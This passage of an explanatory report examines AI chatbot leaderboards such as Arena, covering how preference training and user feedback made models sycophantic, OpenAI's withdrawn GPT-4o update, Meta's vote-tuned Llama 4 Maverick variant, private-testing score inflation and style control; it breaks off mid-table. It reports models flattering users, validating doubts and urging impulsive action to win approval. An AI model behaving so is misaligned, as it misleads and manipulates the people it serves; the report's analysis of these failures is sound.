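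This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main cause of flattery in these models, but weaker evidence that human approval had little to do with it. Larger chatbots, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the instruction-tuning examples. If those chatbots learned to flatter from human ratings, the small models could have picked up the habit by imitating them, and it would appear in the study as an effect of instruction tuning. The largest model studied had only 8 billion parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently.

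Training on automated grades can also make a model more sycophantic, without any human votes. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions included rewarding answers that validate the user's views. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the grades. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the grader rewarded these qualities and in 36.9% when the grader rewarded their opposites. Because the researchers picked the qualities for their likely link to sycophancy, the 3-point gap shows that this can happen, but not how often.

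### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of user approval making a chatbot worse is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and had begun withdrawing it by 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

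The update had added a new reward to the model's training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

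OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't test it by retraining the model with the thumbs data left out. Still, the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own use of feedback. The account is also compatible with the results from the small open models, since a model can learn to flatter before anyone rates its answers and then flatter more when its developer gives ratings more weight.

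A thumbs-up differs from an arena vote because the user sees only one answer. But OpenAI had also tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it. In such tests, it measures thumbs ratings, how much people use the model, and which of two side-by-side answers they prefer. That last comparison is close to an arena vote. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response.

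## Can a model be tuned to win votes without becoming more capable?

In April 2025, OpenAI seems to have made GPT-4o more flattering by accident. That same month, Meta put a chatbot on Arena that it had customised to please people, and the chatbot took second place. The version Meta released to the public under almost the same name came 32nd.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models from its new Llama 4 family. The larger one, Maverick, was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1,417. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher.

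The announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", a phrase that was easy to miss. Willison reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction because the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. Many users noticed that Llama 4 behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), called the Arena version's character "juvenile" but found the released model "quite smart", with a reasonable tone.

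On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, with their prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to add the released version to the ranking and to update its policies. By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

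Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules, according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* confirms that LMArena then changed the rules. Some weeks later, LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, because nobody could download the model in second place.

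### The answers that won

The Decoder reported that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of rival models, and full of emoticons. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter found it hard to spot one that didn't open with praise, such as "That's a very insightful question!" In *Llama does not look good 4 anything* (2025), Mowshowitz called the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and wondered whether people really prefer flattery and padding.

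Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* makes the more serious charge that users chose answers that were often incorrect as well as wordy. Its writer went through the battles but gives no count of the errors. All of these readers also knew which model had written the answers and that it had a bad reputation, while the voters had judged them blind.

Length and formatting probably didn't account for all of the model's advantage. With style control on, it fell from second place to fifth. If the experimental and released versions had differed only in the features that style control measures, the adjustment should have brought the experimental version down much closer to the released version's rank. Style control didn't measure praise or emoji, and the model also did worse when LMArena tried controlling for tone and emoji.

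The experimental version may also have been better at some tasks, but Meta never released it, so there are no independent benchmark results to compare with its votes. The released version did respectably on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, placed it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

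32nd place probably made the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many models on Arena had very close scores, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When scores are that close, a model can drop 30 places without a collapse in quality.

### What people at Meta said

Meta denied training Llama 4 on the questions in standard benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, called the accusation "simply not true" and blamed the models' uneven quality on services that hadn't finished setting them up. Meta didn't deny a second accusation, that it had given Arena a special version. A spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat.

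Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was franker in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that spring. He said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He had a motive to belittle the ranking, since the released model then stood 35th. But his remark is more credible than a typical company statement because it also devalues a score that Meta had advertised at the launch.

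"Relatively easy" may understate the work involved. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the run-up to the launch.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun also said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

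LeCun was not a close witness, although the press reported his remarks as a confession. By his own account, he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms with the new management. His quoted remarks are about benchmarks in general. They add little about Arena beyond what Meta had already said in April 2025, that the ranked model and the released model were different.

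In July 2026, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave another explanation for Llama 4's troubles. He said in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that Meta had put everything it had into Llama 3 and so had fallen behind on reasoning and other important techniques. If that is right, Meta took second place in the votes even though it was behind on the technology. Fortune (2026) brought up the episode again when Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, noting that the company had been caught manipulating benchmark results before.

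### An experiment with Arena's data

Meta didn't publish its tuning method, so the Llama case can't show what a developer gains from training on Arena's own data. Singh and colleagues tested this directly. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena and which had complained to the site that its models appeared too rarely.

They trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The share of training examples that came from Arena battles was zero for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The remaining examples came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and other languages. All three copies trained for 1,300 steps, with 128 examples in each step.

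The researchers then gave each copy the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a set of difficult English requests from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and picked the winner. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Relative gain in win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
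| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 112.3% | 65.9% |

The gains of "up to 112%" in the paper's abstract are relative increases in win rate, not in Arena score. The win rate rose from 23.5% for the copy with no Arena data to 49.9%, an increase of 26.4 percentage points. If the baseline had been 50%, the same rise would have been a gain of 53%.

The copy without Arena data scored about 205 points below Llama 3.1 8B on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the copy with the most Arena data was level with it. About three quarters of that improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data.

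LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this result doesn't show that anyone could gain 112% on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with a language model as the judge. That is correct, but ArenaHard is still related to Arena. Arena's own team published it, and its results have a 98.6% correlation with the ranking from human votes.

The correlation describes how well the test ranks models in general, though, and it may not hold for a model trained on very similar prompts. GPT-4o may also favor bold type and long answers. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a great deal on Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how many more human votes the model would win.

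### Did the models get better at anything else?

The slight dip in MMLU scores while win rates doubled doesn't really support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains were highly specific to Arena. MMLU mostly tests facts, which a model learns in pre-training, and replacing some of the later training examples with Arena's probably wouldn't add many. A model could get much better at fixing code or following instructions and still score 66% on MMLU. The dip also didn't grow with the amount of Arena data, since the copy trained on 70% Arena data scored higher than the copy trained on 30%.

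The experiment did not include a test on open-ended requests from outside Arena. If the copies trained on Arena data also wrote better emails for office workers, or better explanations for schoolchildren, the training would have made them more useful, regardless of its effect on their rank.

Some evidence suggests that tuning for votes can make a model less capable. Lambert wrote that many open models had done well on Arena by sacrificing important skills such as mathematics and code, but he named no models and gave no figures. Firmer evidence comes from the experiment in which training for warmth raised error rates by about 7 percentage points, though that training was not meant to win votes.

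### Who gets the data

If Arena data is this valuable, it matters who has it. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in battles between January 2024 and April 2025.

| Models | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI's | 20.4% |
| of which Google's | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
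| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena replied that open models had 40.9%, and that the researchers had reached 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. Adding the two kinds of open model in the table gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about whether "open" should include models that anyone can download but whose licences are restrictive. By either count, two companies had about as much data as all the open models combined.

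Much of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. On some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a sensible way to run a website, but it also gives the leading developers the most data to help them stay ahead.

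Developers can collect a larger share of prompts by entering more models. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Hosting also affects what data a developer gets. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the battles involving its model, which include the votes. Prompts arrive before anyone has voted, so big companies that host their own models automatically get only a record of what people ask and how their models answer. To learn from that record what people like, they also need the votes or a good guess at them.

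### Voters' taste or practice on their questions?

A model that trains on Arena battles can raise its rank by learning that voters like long answers with bold type and a compliment at the top, which doesn't make it better at answering their requests. Training can also raise its rank by making it better at handling the requests people actually send, such as a half-finished program or a badly worded riddle.

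The Cohere experiment mixes the two. Each training example needs an answer as well as a prompt, so the copies with more Arena data were trained on more Arena prompts and more of the kind of answer that appears there. If those answers came from larger models, the small model may also have learned from their content.

Separating these effects would require training two more copies of the model, one on Arena prompts with short, plain answers and the other on ordinary prompts with answers rewritten in the style that wins votes. If human voters then preferred the first copy to the original, training on Arena prompts would explain much of the gain in votes.

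The Llama case looks more like tuning to voters' taste. The experimental version's manner stood out to nearly everyone who read its answers, and Zuckerberg spoke of tuning a version of the same model rather than building a stronger one. But the tuning could have included practice on Arena prompts, and nobody can rule that out without access to the experimental model.

A model could also be tuned to memorise particular questions, because Arena's prompts often repeat. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. About a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January.

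One of the paper's examples of an Arena-style prompt is "How many r's are there in strawberry?" A model can learn the answer without getting better at counting letters. Exact repeats of prompts are too rare to explain a doubled win rate, but one month's prompts clearly help predict the next month's.

Even honest practice has limits, because Arena's visitors don't ask about everything. One collection of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Prompts could be no longer than 12,000 characters, a few pages, so a model could be poor with long documents without losing votes. The released Maverick had that weakness, answering only 28.1% of questions about 120,000-token stories correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

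In July 2025 *Business Insider* reported that contractors were working to raise the rank of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on Arena's web development leaderboard, according to a summary by AI CERTs. Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the leaderboard's tasks. LMArena's chief executive reportedly called this a normal part of developing a model. That may well be true if the work also makes the model better at building websites outside the leaderboard.

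Zuckerberg told Patel in the interview that optimising too much for benchmarks like Arena had "led us astray", because it hadn't produced the best product or the most use of Meta's own assistant. He said Meta would instead rely on what the assistant's users said they wanted and how they behaved. Those also measure what people like, and OpenAI had just withdrawn a model after giving more weight to one of them.

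## Does private testing before release inflate scores?

Private testing can inflate a new model's score by chance, perhaps by 10 to 25 points if a company tests a few dozen variants and publishes only the best. This inflation is large enough to matter among the leading models, but it fades as people vote on the model after its release. A company can also learn from testing which of its candidates people really prefer, and that gain lasts. Much of the argument over private testing comes from failing to separate these two effects.

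In a private test, the developer gives Arena access to an unreleased model, which the site enters in ordinary battles under a code name. Arena tells voters that these models give them early access to new AI. Once the score has settled, Arena reports it privately to the developer and takes the model off the site. The developer can then launch the model, change it or drop it. If the developer drops it, nobody else learns the score.

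Developers have a good reason to test models privately before release. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a developer usually finishes with several candidates that are about equally good overall but have different strengths. Asking real people is a sensible way to choose one. The researchers' main complaint was that developers disclosed scores selectively, so the public saw only the winner's score.

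### The accusation

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for code-named models. Meta had 27 variants, all tested in March, more than any other company. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

The researchers argued that Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions, and that most developers didn't know they could. They also suspected that the practice began before the period their data covered. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took first place the next day. They thought a company was unlikely to top the ranking twice in a week without testing several versions at once. That seems right, but two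 versions a week apart don't show that a company was testing as many as 27.

The researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private models, so they estimated the benefit of private testing from simulations and their own tests.

### How much luck is worth

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each gets about 3,300 votes. In Arena's mid-November table, a model with that many votes had a 95% interval of ±13 points. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points.

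Some of the 27 variants will score too high and others too low. These errors average out to zero, but the company publishes only the highest score. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 13 points too high even though the variants are equally good.

The table gives the average inflation for other cases. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking. The figures in the 1,000-vote column are based on the assumption that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes.

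| Equal variants tested | Highest score, in standard deviations above the true value | Inflation at 1,000 votes each | At 3,300 votes | At 15,800 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 27 | 15 | 8 |

An extra 13 points would have moved the tenth-placed model in Arena's 22 November ranking up to third. Each additional variant adds less than the one before, so testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds only two or three points.

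These figures assume that the variants' errors are unrelated. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. On a fixed test, an easy set of questions raises every variant's score, so choosing the top scorer benefits less from luck. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, the lead needed to rule out luck among 27 related variants was the same as for 5 to 19 unrelated ones. In an arena, however, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so the errors should be less related and the table more accurate.

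### What fades and what stays

Real variants are not equally good. Suppose their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then vary for both reasons:

standard deviation of measured scores = √(10² + 6.6²) ≈ 12 points

The best of 27 will measure about 2.0 × 12 = 24 points above the average variant. The part that is real depends on how much of the variation is real:

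real gain = 24 × 10² / (10² + 6.6²) ≈ 17 points

The other 7 points are luck. The company has found a variant that voters prefer, but has overestimated how much they prefer it.

Votes cast after the launch reduce the 7 points but not the 17, because new voters have no reason to repeat the lucky errors. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the 7 points shrink as the old votes become a smaller share of the total, to about 3.5 after another 3,300 votes and less than 1 after another 30,000. If Arena discards the old votes, the 7 points disappear at once, though the new score will have an ordinary random error of its own.

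*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that LMArena linked to in its reply, treats the lasting gain as a success because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers pick the best model. This is reasonable if the company releases the variant that earned the score, which Meta didn't do with Llama 4 Maverick. But "best" here means preferred by voters, who may choose a variant because it is more accurate or because it is more flattering.

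The lasting gain also goes only to companies that run the tests. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models. The family with the lower average score came out ahead because its developer could test several variants, while the rival entered only one. Suppose the first developer's variants average 1,490 points and the second's average 1,500. If the first tests 27 and finds one that is truly worth 1,507, while the second launches a typical one, the ranking will correctly put the first developer's model on top, but this doesn't show that the first company builds better models in general.

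### Two simulations

In the original version of their main simulation, Singh and colleagues showed private testing adding about 100 points. LMArena objected that they had drawn scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and taken the highest, so the result depended on how wide they had chosen to make the curve. That was a fair criticism. In a revised version, the researchers generated battles and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them, and testing 20 variants added about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the revised paper still gives 100 points for ten variants, presumably a leftover.)

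Even the lower figure mostly reflects real differences between the variants. The highest of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is four times the random error in a score based on 3,300 votes. If the simulated models had about that many votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points.

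LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data and using identical variants so that any gain would be due to luck. With 50 variants at 3,000 votes each, the gain was about 11 points, a little below the 15 in the table for a similar case. The company called the effect minimal. It is much smaller than 100 points, but larger than the 7 points that separated first place from second in November.

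*Feedback on Figure 7* also assumes at least 3,000 battles per model. At Arena's current minimum of 1,000, the 11 points would rise to about 19.

### Two live tests

In March 2025, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, without telling Arena they were the same. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both strong candidates for release according to Cohere's internal measures.

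| Models entered | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies (8B) | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 17 | 4 |
| Two different versions (32B) | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores don't show a difference in performance. It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, which the revised paper includes.

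The 17-point gap between the copies' scores, 1,069 and 1,052, is ordinary noise. Two identical models with intervals this wide would end up at least that far apart about a quarter of the time. The researchers already knew the copies were equally good, and wanted to show that a company could publish the higher score and withhold the lower one even when the intervals overlap. Choosing the higher score added 8.5 points to what a single entry would get on average if either score were equally likely.

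Noise alone is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two different versions. Equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at winning votes. Luck probably still explains some of the gap, because the paper presents these scores as the extremes of what the two versions obtained.

### Who could test, and who knew

LMArena denied giving big companies special treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as it wanted if the site had room, and that large companies tested more because they built more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

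This comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most private models in the researchers' count. Cohere's number also results partly from the dispute. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested a model privately before they began the experiments for their paper. They had learned that other companies were testing several variants at once only after asking Arena, in November 2024, why a Cohere model appeared so rarely.

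LMArena also rejected the phrase "unstated policy", because it had published its rules on 1 March 2024. Those rules covered much of what the critics described. They allowed a developer to test an unreleased model anonymously and withdraw it, and the site would share the score privately (LMSYS, 2024).

However, the rules referred to "the model" in the singular, and LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants. That promise suggests the existing rules were unclear. The existence of private testing was public from 2024, but a small developer reading the rules could easily have missed that it was allowed to enter a dozen versions and keep the best.

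### Removing models and choosing who plays

In the same paper, Singh and colleagues criticised how Arena retires models. The site officially listed 47 as retired, but they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, mostly without announcement. Of the models retired without announcement, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

Removing a model can make its score less reliable as well as less visible. A retired model's score comes from battles with older opponents on older prompts. Its ranking against a new model depends on indirect comparisons through other models, and these comparisons become weaker as more of the old opponents are removed. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each model's strength stays the same, so a shift in what people ask can distort comparisons between models from different periods.

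The researchers wanted Arena to retire the same proportion of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, and to announce every removal. They also wanted it to return to scheduling the battles that would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking, a method its founders had proposed. LMArena said that showing new models more often lets it collect data on them quickly.

### Entering the same model more than once

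Even without private tests, a company can benefit from luck by openly entering two nearly identical models and hoping that one scores well. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps the company, assuming that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

A copy of a model gives the company another draw in what the researchers call a lottery, because it gets its own battles and its own random error. It also becomes a new opponent for other models, which can raise or lower their scores. Hays and colleagues proved that this second effect becomes small when there are many votes. In a large arena, a copy therefore helps the company if the model has a real chance of coming first in a ranking that matters to the company, such as the overall ranking or one for open-weight models, and the company isn't already sure to win it.

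If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one company enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance.

The researchers tested this with realistic scores by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones, simulating new votes and adding copies of each model in turn. With a single copy, some models rose seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding and expert prompts, where each pair of models had been compared 30 times or fewer.

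One extra draw can make a difference of seven places because scores are often close together. In November, the tenth-placed model was only 6 points behind the fifth. At 3,300 votes per entry, having two copies adds about 4 points, which would have moved the tenth-placed model up to sixth.

Companies enter closely related models, usually for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text ranking at two settings, High and Max. Users may well want to know which setting works better, and the two presumably give different answers. But listing both also gave Anthropic two chances at a high rank.

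### A rule against lucky copies

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company must rank its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than a model its company ranked above it.

Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,505 and copy 2 scores 1,520, the rule lowers copy 2 to 1,505. If copy 1 scores higher, the rule changes nothing. Either way, the company's best score is copy 1's score, so entering copy 2 gains it almost nothing, though copy 2 still slightly affects other models' scores. Arena wouldn't have to work out which models are copies, which would be difficult when it can't inspect them.

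The rule depends on companies ranking their models correctly. If a company wrongly puts its weaker model first, the better one can't rise above it, however many votes it gets. A company might also misreport on purpose. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one, but only the open-weight one has a chance of winning its category. An unlucky score for the closed model would also lower the open-weight model's score, so the company would be tempted to rank the open-weight model first.

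To limit the damage, the researchers suggest enforcing a company's order only where the models' confidence intervals overlap. Another version applies the rule separately within each category, which removes the reason to misreport in the example. Arena's published rules don't include this requirement. The proposal also wouldn't stop a company from testing privately before it decides what to enter. Hays and colleagues consider private tests useful for learning how a company should rank its own models, and note that the tests can't inflate a public score calculated only from fresh votes.

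### The rules now

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow companies to test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". A test runs until the model has enough votes for a stable score or the company withdraws it. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score.

Arena has tightened its rules to ensure that the model it scores is the one people can use. A company that wants a score ready for launch day, before its model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical and release the model within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public one. Meta's experimental Maverick could not have kept its place under this rule. Companies must also keep a ranked model available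 for at least 30 days.

On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for the scores of models that it had tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has collected "enough fresh votes". In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised to mark models until they had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The actual tag improves on this by covering every developer that tests privately, but outsiders can't tell how many votes are enough.

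Arena also hasn't said whether votes from before release still count once the tag comes off. If they do, some of the luck stays in the score for a while. Leaving them out would be technically simple. In July 2026, without giving a reason, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although the model had been listed there since June.

Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which is the only one of the five changes requested by Singh and colleagues that it has clearly made. It hasn't banned companies from withdrawing scores or limited how many variants they can test at once (the researchers suggested a maximum of three). Its sampling rules have become less specific. The April 2026 version included an example of how Arena adjusts sampling, which was to enter new and leading models in battles more often. The current version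 refers only to "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

The public therefore still doesn't know how many variants a company tested before a launch, what they scored or how many it withdrew. Yang and Chen suggest judging a lead without that information by calculating how many hidden variants it would take to explain the lead. They applied this method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their results on fixed benchmarks. One top model's lead could withstand 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how similar they were, and 27 only if they were very similar. Another lead held up under all the main assumptions they tried.

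They also found that, even assuming no private testing, 391 of 394 leads between closely ranked models from different developers were not statistically significant. For models ranked next to each other, ordinary noise is often a bigger problem than hidden testing. To deal with hidden testing, Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tried and keep a record of how they chose the set. The alternative is to score the chosen model on new data, which for Arena would mean counting only votes cast after launch.

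### Who pays Arena

Arena earns some of its money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, LMArena announced a paid service for AI developers and other businesses (*AI Evaluations*). Customers get detailed evaluations based on the site's votes, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times.

The service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 million a year by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI and other firms that supply human judgements for refining models. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised a further $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

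This creates a conflict of interest like that of a credit-rating agency paid by the companies whose debt it rates. A ranking that annoys a large customer could cost Arena money. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay for the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena also earns more when they test more. If private tests of unreleased models are part of what they buy, a limit of three variants at a time would reduce Arena's income.

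When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, without preferential treatment and regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to reserve a sizable share of its battles for public and open-source models, keep important datasets public, and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

Outsiders can check some of this by running Arena's open ranking code on the votes it releases and looking for scores that the published method doesn't explain. Neither the code nor the released votes would show how many variants a paying customer tested and withdrew. Singh and colleagues collected their data before the paid service existed, so their data can't show this either.

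## Does correcting for style give a truer ranking?

Style control can move a model by dozens of places, but nobody has shown that the new order is more accurate. The best test so far compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven capability benchmarks. The ranking corrected for formatting matched all seven slightly less well than the raw ranking did, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

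### How far models move

When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, five models were tied for 6th place in the raw ranking. The correction spread them between 4th and 18th. The table shows where LMSYS ranked these five models and Claude 3 Opus under three versions of the correction.

| Model | Raw | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
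| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A model's corrected rank depends on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus could rank 14th, 8th or 10th on the same votes. It ranked highest, at 8th, when the regression included only formatting, probably because it used little formatting and because correcting for formatting alone also removes part of the effect of length.

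On SEAL Showdown, the correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st. Corrections for different features can also cancel out. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 rose from 9th to 5th when corrected for formatting alone, but fell to 10th when corrected for length alone and to 11th for loading time alone. It stayed 9th when all three corrections were applied together.

The largest shifts were on Compar:IA. Three models from the French company Mistral were 2nd, 3rd and 9th in the raw ranking that Zilinskas and colleagues calculated. Correcting for formatting alone moved them to 15th, 24th and 33rd. When the researchers also corrected for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43.

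The changes in score behind these moves are small. The raw and formatting-corrected scores have a correlation of 0.985, and the predicted winner differs in only 5.3% of battles. Many models have almost the same score, so a small change can move one past many others.

The current gap between Arena's rankings with and without style control is harder to state. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. Anyone can calculate the gap from Arena's published dataset, but the announcement of that dataset gives no figure. The "raw rank" column doesn't show it, because Arena uses that term for a model's position by score without ties, not its position before style control.

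### Does the new order look right?

Compar:IA also applies style control by default, and visitors can switch it off. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded what the switch did on 27 July 2026, when the live ranking had 112 models:

| Model | Raw place | Style-controlled place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
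| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The corrected order puts GPT-5.3 above Mistral Medium, as most people who follow AI would expect, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because the expectation comes from other rankings and from reputation. Style control had the same problem from the start. LMSYS developed it partly because GPT-4o-mini seemed too high and Claude too low, so a correction that lowered one and raised the other was likely to look like an improvement.

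The Gemini models also seem misranked, both with and without style control. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. But voters on Compar:IA put Flash ten places above Pro, and style control widened the gap to 15 places.

### The comparison with benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with tests that involve no voting. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. "Full correction" in the table means correcting for formatting, length and language together.

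| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting corrected | Full correction | Change from correcting formatting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
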